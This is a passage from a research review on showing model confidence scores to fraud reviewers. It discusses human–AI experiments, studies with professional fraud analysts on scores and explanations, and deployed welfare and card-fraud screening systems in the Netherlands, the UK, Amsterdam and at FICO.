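The number $b$ is general trust in the system, and $w$ is sensitivity to its stated confidence. After each outcome, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. The average participant started with $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, and so treated a stated 90% as about 89%. If one such answer turns out to be wrong, and the learning rate for both numbers is 0.18 (a value chosen here for illustration), $b$ falls to 0.44 and $w$ to 0.34. The participant then treats the next stated 90% as only 76%.

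The conditions in the experiment were ideal for this kind of learning because half of the system's answers were wrong, so participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. A fraud reviewer checking 50 flags that are truly 95% reliable can expect to find two or three wrong ones, and may not learn that they were wrong for months. If the reviewer lets a wrong flag stand, nobody may ever discover the mistake. An organisation that displays overconfident percentages should therefore correct them itself rather than expect staff to learn to adjust for them on the job.

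### How the system's confidence affects self-confidence

People who see a system's confidence all day may also change how confident they are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make three rounds of 40 income predictions. Participants worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they gave their own prediction and their confidence in it before seeing the system's prediction and confidence. The system was right on 80% of those cases, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

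In the second round, participants' self-confidence moved closer to the system's average. Some of the shift remained in the third round, when the system was gone. It made no significant difference whether the system gave advice, shared the decision or decided everything while the person watched.

Half of the participants received immediate feedback on whether they were right. The drift was weaker for them and no longer statistically significant by the third round, while it was still significant for those without feedback. Fraud reviewers usually work without immediate feedback, so they resemble the second group more closely.

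The drift matters because participants' accuracy did not change with their self-confidence. Averaged over the three rounds, they were right about 64% of the time without the system's help. During the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the system, so moving towards the system's 80% made them more overconfident. In the first round, more accurate participants tended to be more confident, but the relationship was weak ($r = 0.17$) and was no longer significant in the later rounds.

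When the system acted as an adviser, participants with poorly calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct advice and had lower final accuracy. They also accepted less of its wrong advice, probably because they were more confident in general. Displaying high percentages might therefore make some fraud reviewers less willing to follow the system's advice.

Everybody saw the system's confidence in the second round, so there was no control group to show how self-confidence would have changed without it. Li and colleagues argue that the system did not simply make people more confident, because some who started above its average became less confident. But people with extreme scores on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next anyway. The timing is better evidence for the drift, since the gap between people's confidence and the system's narrowed once the system's figures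 appeared.

### Comparing the system's confidence with the person's

Learning to defer compares the system's chance of being right on a case with the person's. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested designs that make a similar comparison but leave the final decision with the person. Participants first made 20 income predictions alone. The researchers fitted a simple set of decision rules to each participant's answers and let the participant edit the rules. To estimate how likely the participant was to be right on a new case, they applied these rules to similar past cases with known outcomes.

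The 289 participants then judged 20 more cases under one of five conditions. The system alone was right on 70% of them.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help from the system | 72.1% |
| The system's prediction and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The prediction, with estimates of how likely the system and the person each were to be right | 75.8% |
| The prediction, but only after deciding alone if the person was the likelier to be right | 76.7% |
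| An explanation, with the prediction hidden if the person was the likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing only the system's confidence did not improve accuracy. People agreed with the system more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy was three to five percentage points higher with all three designs that used both estimates. Only the version that changed the order of decisions had a conventionally significant advantage over showing the system's confidence ($p = 0.027$, compared with $p = 0.078$ for the other two).

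When the prediction was hidden, people could not benefit from it on cases where the system was right and they were wrong. Having people decide before seeing the prediction avoided this problem. A fraud team would have difficulty estimating each reviewer's accuracy, because the researchers' method required similar past cases with reliable outcomes, which are hard to find for new fraud schemes.

There is also a theoretical reason why calibrated confidence may not be enough. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study decisions that combine the system's probability $b$ with the person's own confidence $h$, formed before seeing $b$. In a fraud setting, both would refer to the chance of fraud. The two are perfectly aligned if

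$$P(\text{fraud} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{fraud} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

In other words, cases that look at least as suspicious to both the person and the system must be at least as likely to be fraudulent. A calibrated system can break this condition, as in this invented example:

| System's fraud probability | Fraud when the reviewer is suspicious | Fraud when the reviewer is not suspicious | Fraud overall |
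|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| 80% | 156 of 160 (97.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Both percentages are exactly right overall. But among orders that the reviewer does not find suspicious, those marked 80% are less likely to be fraudulent than those marked 60%. For example, the 80% orders might involve many purchases going to one address, which an experienced reviewer sometimes recognises as a student hall. Given the online merchant's costs, rejecting an order was cheaper than approving it when the probability of fraud was above about 21%. A reviewer who is not suspicious should therefore approve the 80% orders and reject the 60% ones, which a reviewer who treats a higher percentage as a stronger reason to reject would not do.

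Corvelo Benz and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of them proved that this problem can arise for a rational person using calibrated confidence. In that work, decisions were also better where the two kinds of confidence were more closely aligned. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that improving alignment would improve decisions.

According to the 2026 paper, alignment also makes good decisions easier to learn. With perfect alignment, the best policy for each level of the reviewer's self-confidence is a single cutoff on the system's probability. If a reviewer distinguishes five levels of suspicion and the system can show 100 different percentages, the reviewer has to learn five cutoffs instead of the right action for each of 500 combinations.

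The paper measures this with regret, the total benefit lost while learning compared with using the best policy from the start. Over $T$ decisions, with $|H|$ levels of self-confidence and $|B|$ possible system probabilities, any learner faces some situations where the expected regret is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$$

Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep it to the order of

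$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot T \log T}$$

The number of possible system probabilities no longer matters. On data from two earlier experiments with people, a learning algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that did not, even when the alignment was only approximate. This result for algorithms does not show that people learn faster too.

The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the true outcome after every decision, including what the other choice would have earned. Fraud reviewers often cannot find this out for rejected orders.

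Alignment in this sense is different from the drift in self-confidence. If a reviewer copied a calibrated system's probability exactly, the two would be perfectly aligned, but the reviewer would add nothing. A reviewer is useful when their suspicion reflects facts that the system lacks, and drift towards the system's figures could make it reflect those facts less.

### When the person and the system disagree

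A confidence figure matters most when the reviewer and the system disagree, which may also be when it is least reliable. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), using two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems built for the competition. For some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

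When players and systems disagreed, the systems' confidence was almost no help in choosing the right answer. One question asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine, and the players correctly answered nitrogen. One system also gave nitrogen, with 87% confidence, and the players kept their answer although another system gave carbon with 93%.

Gor and colleagues attribute the problem to poor calibration, but perfect calibration would not remove it. A calibrated 90% is an average over all cases with that figure, including those where the person agrees. Suppose there are two possible answers, the system is right with probability $a$, the person with probability $h$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

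$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + (1-a)h}$$

If the system is 90% accurate, the person is 80% accurate and their mistakes are independent, the system is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree on whether there is fraud. If both are 90% accurate, it is right in 50% of them. A skilled fraud analyst who has examined a case and disagrees with a flag shown at 90% confidence therefore has less reason to defer than the figure suggests. In practice, the mistakes are seldom independent, because the same disguised fraud may mislead both the analyst and the system.

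Players also stuck with a wrong answer when one of the two systems gave the same answer, failing to switch to a correct alternative 64.5% of the time. A fraud screen that shows several scores from similar models could create the same false reassurance.

Players also had to decide in advance whether to let a system answer other questions on its own. They could mute a system, which stopped it from answering those questions for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average by muting than they would have without it, but 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal. Teams judged the systems mainly by their recent accuracy.

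The task also affects whether a percentage is the right kind of help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares probabilities with written and visual explanations. The researchers fixed the system's accuracy at 60% and gave each participant ten problems.

In the first comparison, 100 people solved visual puzzles by working out a missing pattern. Those without help got 24.6% right. The groups that saw the system's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the highest score came from the group that also saw a probability for every possible answer. That group also corrected the largest share of the system's errors, 37.5%, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations written by a language model. However, the differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant, and the explanations and probabilities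 came from different systems.

The result was the opposite for 80 people who answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% with explanations written by a language model, 55.5% with explanations by human experts, 48.5% with the answer alone and 47.0% with probabilities. The language model's explanations helped people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, but participants missed more than half of its errors.

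A likely reason is that the question contains everything needed to check a logical argument, so a reader can find the faulty step. Fraud cases are only partly like this. A reviewer can check a claim that the billing and delivery addresses differ, but not how often such a difference means fraud. A written explanation suits the first kind of claim, and a percentage shown with the data behind it suits the second.

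After the puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues applied an automatic routing rule to the answers from the group that saw probabilities. The rule used the system's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and the person's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, so people did not make full use of the probabilities they saw. The researchers did not test the rule on a separate group, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

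### From short tasks to fraud queues

None of these experiments gave people more cases than they had time to examine. In the income task, participants judged every case themselves before deciding whose answer to use, and had to wait ten seconds before they could submit, so they could not save effort by trusting the system. Showing confidence scores to fraud reviewers is mainly meant to help them save effort on some cases and spend it on others, which final accuracy on 40 equally examined cases does not measure.

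Participants also had little chance to learn anything the system didn't know, so the experiments probably underestimate what people can add. Experiments with lay participants cannot show how much new evidence, such as a payslip, helps, or whether experience makes analysts better or worse at using a confidence percentage. Experiments with professionals address part of this.

The mix of cases was unrealistic too. Marusich and colleagues made each answer correct in half of the trials, and Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, 40 random payments would usually include no fraud, and nearly all would be labelled "legitimate" with very high confidence. Even in the merchant's review band, only about six in 40 would be fraudulent. People who see almost only legitimate payments may stop looking carefully,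 and a half-hour task with a few cents at stake cannot show what happens after months of such work.

Showing people the data basis is also untested. The wording in the income task referred to similar people but did not include how many there were or when their data was collected. A suitable experiment would give people 100 claims and enough time to open ten. Some would see the percentage alone, others would see it with its data basis, and nobody would learn the outcomes until the end. Researchers would then count how many wrongly flagged claimants each group cleared and how much fraud each group missed.

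## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Two linked experiments tested how professional analysts' decisions change when they see a model's score. Both used real payments with known outcomes from the online merchant described earlier, and researchers from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, worked on both. The same three analysts took part in both experiments. No others were available, so the researchers could not show the score to some analysts and withhold it from others. Instead, they varied the payments, and every analyst worked under every condition.

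### A test with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments

Jesus and colleagues chose 1,300 payments from the merchant's review band so that half were fraudulent. The analysts had to approve or decline each one. They judged the first 200 from the transaction details alone, the next 200 with the fraud score added, and the last 900 with both the score and an explanation of it.

Analysts took an average of 44.6 seconds per decision with the score and 59.5 seconds without it. But their accuracy fell from 62.0% to 51.0% with the score, about the same as tossing a coin. The fall had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 10% level Jesus and colleagues had set, but not at the more usual 5% level.

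The analysts also stopped agreeing with each other. The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often pairs of analysts agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa fell from 0.41 to −0.02, which is no better than chance. This sounds dramatic, but the three analysts judged the same payments in only about an eighth of each sample, or roughly 25 payments per stage. The share of those payments on which all three agreed fell from 65% to 45%, a difference of about five payments. Jesus and colleagues themselves suggest that the set was too small.

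### A test at the real fraud rate

In the second experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the band's actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments in each condition, and let analysts escalate payments as they could at work. The analysts had not judged any of these payments before. The peer-reviewed version, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, reports the same results.

| | First experiment, no score | First experiment, score | Second experiment, no score | Second experiment, score |
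|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per payment | 59.5 s | 44.6 s | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Share of frauds caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Share of honest payments rejected | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Payments escalated | not possible | not possible | 5.9% | 2.2% |

This time analysts were more accurate when they saw the score ($p = 0.03$), because they rejected fewer honest customers. They caught almost exactly the same share of frauds. They were also more confident, giving the highest confidence rating to 24% of their decisions, compared with 12% without the score.

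The times in the second experiment include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated payment. Escalations add $0.059 \times 600 = 35$ seconds to the average without the score and 13 seconds with it. The analysts' own decisions therefore took about 44 seconds without the score and 38 with it. Of the 28 seconds saved per payment, about 22 came from escalating less and only 6 from deciding faster.

### Percent dollar regret

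Accuracy treats a $20 payment like a $2,000 one and a missed fraud like a rejected customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore judged the analysts mainly by percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,V_R + \alpha V_M}{(1 + \lambda)\,V_H}$$

Here $V_R$ is the total value of the honest payments that analysts rejected, $V_M$ the value of the frauds they approved, and $V_H$ the value of all honest payments. The other symbols stand for the cost estimates given earlier: the chance that a rejected customer abandons the purchase ($\beta = 0.5$) or leaves for good ($\delta = 0.1$), and, as multiples of the payment, the customer's future business ($\lambda = 3$) and the cost of a missed fraud ($\alpha = 3$). With these values, the formula becomes

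$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,V_R + 3\,V_M}{4\,V_H}$$

The score lowered regret from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not a significant change. A simplified example shows why it moved so little when accuracy rose by almost six points. Suppose the analysts judge 1,000 payments of $100 each, 150 of them fraudulent, and make mistakes at the rates they did in the experiment:

| | Honest customers rejected | Frauds approved | Total loss | PDR |
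|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 159 | 77 | $35,820 | 10.5% |
| With the score | 102 | 76 | $30,960 | 9.1% |
| Approving everything | 0 | 150 | $45,000 | 13.2% |

With the confidence score, the analysts reject 57 fewer honest customers, saving $80 per customer, but catch only one more fraud, saving $300. Missed frauds cause most of the loss with or without the score. The percentages differ slightly from the published ones because real payments vary in value.

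Approving everything would be right more often than the analysts were with or without the score, yet it loses the most money.

Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated regret with other values, such as a missed fraud costing between one and six times the payment, and no combination produced a significant difference. The result is therefore robust to the cost estimates, but the score may still have had an effect. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, the true change in the share caught could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 17. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 49% to 59% would need about 390 frauds per condition, or some 2,600 payments at the band's fraud rate.

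### Why the two experiments disagree

The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the artificial fraud rate as one likely reason. The rate certainly affects the accuracy figures. Half the payments in the first experiment were fraudulent, more than three times the share in the second. Yet the analysts rejected only about a quarter of the payments in the first, not much more than the 22% they rejected without the score in the second. They seem to have had the fraud rate of their normal job in mind, which would have lowered their accuracy in the first experiment.

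But the fraud rate does not explain why the score helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. Reweighting the first experiment's shares of frauds caught and honest payments rejected to a fraud rate of 15% gives an accuracy of 77.0% without the score and 72.1% with it. The accuracy without the score nearly matches the second experiment's 76.6%, but the accuracy with it is still ten points lower than in the second experiment. This calculation assumes that analysts would miss the same share of frauds and reject the same share of honest payments at either fraud rate.

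The resampling may also have changed how useful the score was. The analysts had experience with the system and probably knew roughly how often payments with a given score were fraudulent. Those rates no longer applied once most of the honest payments were removed. A payment with a 10% chance of fraud in the normal band would have a 39% chance in the resampled one, so an analyst who relied on experience of similar scores would have been too lenient. This could explain why the analysts caught fewer frauds, but not why they also rejected more honest customers.

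The reweighted fall of five points could also easily be due to chance. Its margin of error is about nine points either way, because each of the first two stages had around 100 frauds and 100 honest payments.

The response options also differed. Analysts who could not decide had to guess in the first experiment but could escalate the payment in the second, where the researchers counted every escalated payment as correctly decided. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 82% even without the escalated payments, so counting them as correct did not create the improvement.

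The choice of metric explains another disagreement. Jesus and colleagues concluded that the score made decisions worse, while Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that it did not affect the merchant's revenue. If the second study had measured only accuracy, it would have reported a clear benefit.

In both experiments, the analysts always worked without the score first and with it second, so all these comparisons mix any effect of the score with the effects of practice, boredom and fatigue. Practice could account for much of the time saved. In the first experiment, the analysts' decision time fell from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds when the score appeared. When the same people started the second experiment without a score, their own decisions took about 44 seconds, as if they had kept the speed they gained. Practice is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy in the first experiment, but it may have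 contributed to the rise in the second.

### What happened to escalation

Escalation is the closest these experiments come to the choice in the proposal, because an analyst who escalates a payment is selecting it for closer examination. A useful confidence score should help analysts escalate the payments where the first decision is most likely to be wrong. In the second experiment, analysts escalated fewer payments with the score (11 of 500) than without it (about 30 of 500, $p = 0.003$).

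Escalating less would help only if the score resolved the analysts' doubts correctly, and they still made about 89 mistakes with it, including approving 38 frauds. More than 9% of the 404 payments they approved were fraudulent. By the merchant's cost estimates, approving a $100 payment from that group loses $28 on average, which is probably more than the cost of the ten minutes a senior analyst would need to examine it. Senior staff could not have examined all 404, which would have taken 67 hours. Still, the estimates suggest that the analysts were escalating too little before they saw the score, and the score led them to escalate even less.

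The 11 escalations made with the score may have been better chosen than the 30 made without it, but the published results are not enough to tell. Each payment appeared in only one condition, and the researchers assumed that every escalation led to the right answer, without recording what the junior analyst would otherwise have decided.

The score was also a poor version of what the proposal describes. An analyst who saw 540 out of 1000 was not told how many past payments with that score had been fraudulent. The scores covered a narrow range in which the model was already unsure, because every payment came from the review band, apart from any that the merchant's own rules had added in the second experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model detected the same signs of fraud that the analysts would notice themselves, in which case its score gave them little new information.

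In both experiments, analysts had to decide on every payment they were shown, so they could not skip those where the model seemed reliable and spend longer on others. The results therefore provide some evidence about how a score changes individual decisions, but very little about whether it helps people divide their time.

### Explanations with real and meaningless reasons

In the third stage of both experiments, the analysts also saw the six features that had contributed most to the score, coloured red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers calculated these contributions with three methods: LIME, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. In the first experiment, accuracy with explanations was between 56.5% and 59.7%, higher than with the score alone but not significantly so. The methods often listed different features for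 the same payment, and LIME and TreeInterpreter had fewer than a quarter of their listed features in common.

The second experiment added two controls. One showed features picked at random, and the other showed features that could not be related to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the card number.

| What analysts saw with the score | Average time | Time without the escalation penalty | Escalated | PDR |
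|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.3 s | 38 s | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 48 s | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 49 s | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 57.7 s | 42 s | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| Random features | 56.3 s | 49 s | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Irrelevant features | 62.2 s | 53 s | 1.6% | 9.7% |

None of the explanations reduced regret, and the meaningless ones did no worse than the real ones. Yet the analysts gave their highest confidence rating to 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Designers of fraud screens therefore have good reason not to judge a display by how confident it makes people feel.

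The analysts noticed that the random and irrelevant explanations were bad, and rated the information as worse than having no score, yet they escalated even fewer payments than before. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by this stage, since they were faster with random features than with TreeSHAP. But the escalation penalty accounts for that difference. Without it, the analysts spent about as long on a payment in both cases, so they may still have been reading the explanations.

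In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they had approached the payments as they would at work, although one found the experiment much less stressful because there were fewer payments to review. One said explanations were useful for pointing to parts of the data worth checking. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, which made reviews faster. When explanations seemed odd, the students in the earlier study by Weerts and colleagues instead tended to start from the model's confidence score and mentally adjust it up or down.

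The analysts mainly asked for information they could verify. They wanted to check explanations against the rest of the payment data and against their team's usual decisions, and to see how accurate an explanation had been on previous transactions. This is close to asking for a data basis, but for the explanations rather than the score. One analyst also suggested putting the most important facts in one window to avoid scrolling.

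The analysts pointed out two differences between the experiment and their normal work that matter for any confidence display. At work they regularly hear which cases they got wrong, but the experiment gave them no feedback. Their managers also change the priorities, for example by asking for faster reviews around Black Friday. A reviewer with a holiday queue to clear may need to open fewer doubtful cases than in a quiet week, even if the percentages on the screen are the same.

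### Later studies with fraud, money-laundering and tax staff

No published experiment appears to test whether professional fraud staff choose the right cases to examine when they see a confidence score. Experiments of any kind with insurance investigators are also hard to find. The closest recent work, again from Feedzai, is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases included card payments, but also loan applications, incomes and health risks in pregnancy.

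Participants saw a score between 0 and 1, its percentile, and a plot of where it fell among all scores in the dataset. This gave them more context than the merchant's analysts had, but it only showed how unusual a score was, not how often cases with that score turned out to be fraud. The researchers compared eight ways of calculating SHAP-style explanations with showing no explanation. None improved accuracy, but three significantly increased participants' confidence in their decisions.

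The factors that the researchers controlled for produced the more interesting results for the proposal. People took longer and felt less confident when the model was uncertain, which is roughly what a confidence score should encourage. But when the model's score was wrong, they spent no extra time and were only slightly less confident. Their odds of deciding correctly fell by about 80% for each unit of error on the study's scale. A fall of that size would reduce a person's accuracy from 90% to about 63%.

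Participants slowed down for cases where the model was uncertain, but not for those where it was wrong for other reasons. This fits the earlier concern that confident errors go unnoticed. The evidence is indirect, though, because uncertain cases may look harder to a person regardless of the score shown. Participants also had to review the cases in a fixed order and could not go back, so they could not choose which to examine. They became faster with practice, with no measurable change in accuracy, which is another reason to be cautious about the time savings in the merchant experiments.

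Two other studies from 2026 involve staff who investigate money laundering. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. Three full-time analysts used it for a month, and a language model wrote an explanation of why each alert was suspicious. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the earlier rules to 302, and the share that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%. Unproductive alerts therefore fell from 82 a month to about 33.

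The analysts said the written accounts made sorting alerts easier and could help them find high-risk cases with low transaction values, which they might otherwise overlook. But the system changed both how it detected mules and how it described them, so better detection alone could explain the improvement. The 89% may also be too high if the analysts decided which alerts were worthwhile after reading a persuasive account of each one.

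In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared two kinds of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency activity. They preferred explanations that traced the path of the money over lists of important features. They said the lists left them to work out the suspect's intentions themselves. Like the interviews with banking experts, these ratings do not show whether anybody made better decisions.

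The best evidence on letting staff choose their own cases comes from a field experiment on tax audits in Senegal, reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues. Tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audits, and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The audits the algorithm selected uncovered 89% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Inspectors were also 18 percentage points less likely to carry them out, so some of the difference may reflect reluctance to pursue cases they had not picked.

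An earlier paper on the experiment, *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), describes the desk audits, which inspectors carry out from the office, in more detail. Each inspector chose 45% of her cases, another 45% were selected by risk score, and the remaining 10% were selected at random. For some cases in all three groups, inspectors also received the main risks behind the score and third-party data about the taxpayer. A fraud team could test a confidence display with almost the same design, using the random group to find fraud that both the staff and the system miss.

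The Senegalese result is a reason not to assume that selecting cases by score works better than letting experienced staff select them, especially where the data behind the score is poor. The inspectors relied on their own knowledge of taxpayers, not on a displayed percentage, so their success supports letting staff choose cases but doesn't show that a confidence score would help them choose.

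## What deployed fraud systems show their staff

Court rulings, inquiries and agencies' own records describe the five fraud systems below, which decided real claims over several years. None of these records describes a screen that showed staff a percentage together with the past cases it was based on.

| System | What staff saw | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit model, 2013–2020 | Applications selected for review, without the information behind their risk scores | Demand evidence and label a parent a fraudster |
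| UK model for Universal Credit advances | A referral with no risk rating and no sign that a model had made it | Approve or decline the advance |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam, 2023 | The label "investigation-worthy", with data to explain it | Confirm or reject the need for an investigation |
| Falcon, card payments, since 1992 | A score and a list of reasons | Act on the riskiest transactions |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Often nothing, because the software issued the finding itself | Apply the same rules in cases that reached them |

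### Risk scores without reasons in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, introduced its risk classification model in 2013. Every month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones by their risk of being inaccurate, and staff reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reports that these staff had no access to the information behind a particular score. It is less clear whether they saw the score itself.

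Reviewers could ask parents for more evidence, and could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. If a parent was labelled a fraudster and owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed, without checking, that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Parents who asked which information was wrong often got no answer. Some parents lost their homes or went bankrupt. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the government had resigned over the scandal.

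The model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. A list of reasons beside each score might have revealed this to reviewers, but a confidence percentage alone would not have. Even supporting data such as "17 of 20 similar past cases" could have hidden it, if the model used nationality as one measure of similarity.

An accurate percentage could also have misled reviewers about fraud, because the model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate. A form with a missing signature might correctly be rated "95% likely to contain an error", but that rating would be almost no help in judging whether the parent was dishonest. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the operation's costs, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

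Amnesty International blames the scandal on harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and officials who ignored warnings, as well as on the model. How widely staff used the model was still in question years later. In October 2022, the government hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate whether the model had been used for anything beyond selecting applications for manual review, according to a letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), the junior finance minister.

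### Hidden scores and control cases in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deliberately withholds fraud probabilities from the staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances. These advances cover claimants' costs until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, a model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee. The employee receives no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral.

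DWP also mixes in referrals from a randomly selected control group, "to mitigate against human bias". The employee reviews all the available information and approves or declines the advance. The record does not include how many referrals are controls, or whether employees see any other reason for a referral. DWP withholds the number of requests the model scores, but the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch puts it at almost a million a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

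This is close to the opposite of showing reviewers a confidence score. Employees can't defer to a score they don't see, and the control group provides the random checks that a selective system needs. But employees can't tell a request with a 20% fraud probability from one with a 90% probability. That does no harm if every referral gets a full review. If staff are short of time, though, they have to decide for themselves which referrals to examine most closely.

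Hiding the source of a referral from staff makes DWP's performance figures more credible. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. Staff who knew which requests the model had flagged might have declined more of them for that reason alone, which would have inflated the result. Those decisions could then have entered the training data and reinforced the model's predictions.

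The comparison still measures fraud by employees' decisions. A ratio also doesn't show what share of the people the model refers are honest, since that depends on the base rate of fraud. If 5% of the control requests were fraudulent, 85% of the people referred would be honest. DWP reports that a referral delays payment of an approved advance by a median of one day.

The fairness assessment also shows why a single confidence figure may not be accurate for every claimant. The model was more likely to refer people in some age groups than those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of people in those groups were less likely to be correct. A confidence figure averaged over all referrals would therefore tend to overstate the risk for those groups. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected about the same share of each group's referrals. DWP saw minimal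 concerns of discrimination but decided to retrain the model. Big Brother Watch, however, says that internal documents show consistent, statistically significant bias.

### Labels with explanations in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to make Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, easier for staff to understand. The model used 15 features of an application to label it "investigation-worthy" or not. According to *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the system could explain which data had led to a label. The entry does not mention showing staff the underlying score or a confidence figure.

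One employee checked whether a labelled application needed investigation. If it did, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not labelled. The city trained employees to use the model's output and wrote instructions to prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.

Behind the label was a score with a threshold of 0.56. Displaying it as "56%" would have badly misled staff. Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that more than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had previously flagged only about 7% of people. Correcting for this works in the same way as correcting for undersampling. If half the training cases were investigation-worthy, the equivalent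 value of $\beta$ is $0.07/0.93$, or 0.075, and a score of 0.56 becomes

$$p = \frac{0.075 \times 0.56}{0.075 \times 0.56 + 0.44} \approx 9\%$$

This is only a rough indication because the training cases came from past investigations, not a random sample. The 7% is also how often caseworkers flagged people, which may differ from how often an investigation was warranted.

In tests of the original model, the same label was also more reliable for some groups than for others. Of the applicants it flagged, 60.4% of Dutch nationals and 66.7% of non-Dutch nationals warranted investigation. Yet among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 25.9% of Dutch nationals and 43.9% of non-Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports explains that a model generally cannot equalise both measures if the share of applicants who warrant investigation differs between the groups. Confidence figures can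 therefore be accurate for each group while honest members of one group are wrongly flagged more often.

The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reweighted the training cases by nationality, which reduced the difference in tests. Between June and August 2023, it used the model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed.

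Accounts differ on why Smart Check ended. Lighthouse Reports connects the city's decision to the poor results. The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the project's end to concerns in the city council. The Lighthouse account deserves more weight on performance because it uses outcome figures that the city supplied, but it does not show whether the explanations helped staff reject wrong labels.

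### Scores with reasons in card fraud

Card fraud systems have shown analysts the reasons for scores for much longer. Falcon, a neural network that the US company FICO introduced in 1992, scores payments as they happen. According to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, a component called Reason Reporter gives analysts reasons for high scores. FICO filed a patent for Reason Reporter in 1996.

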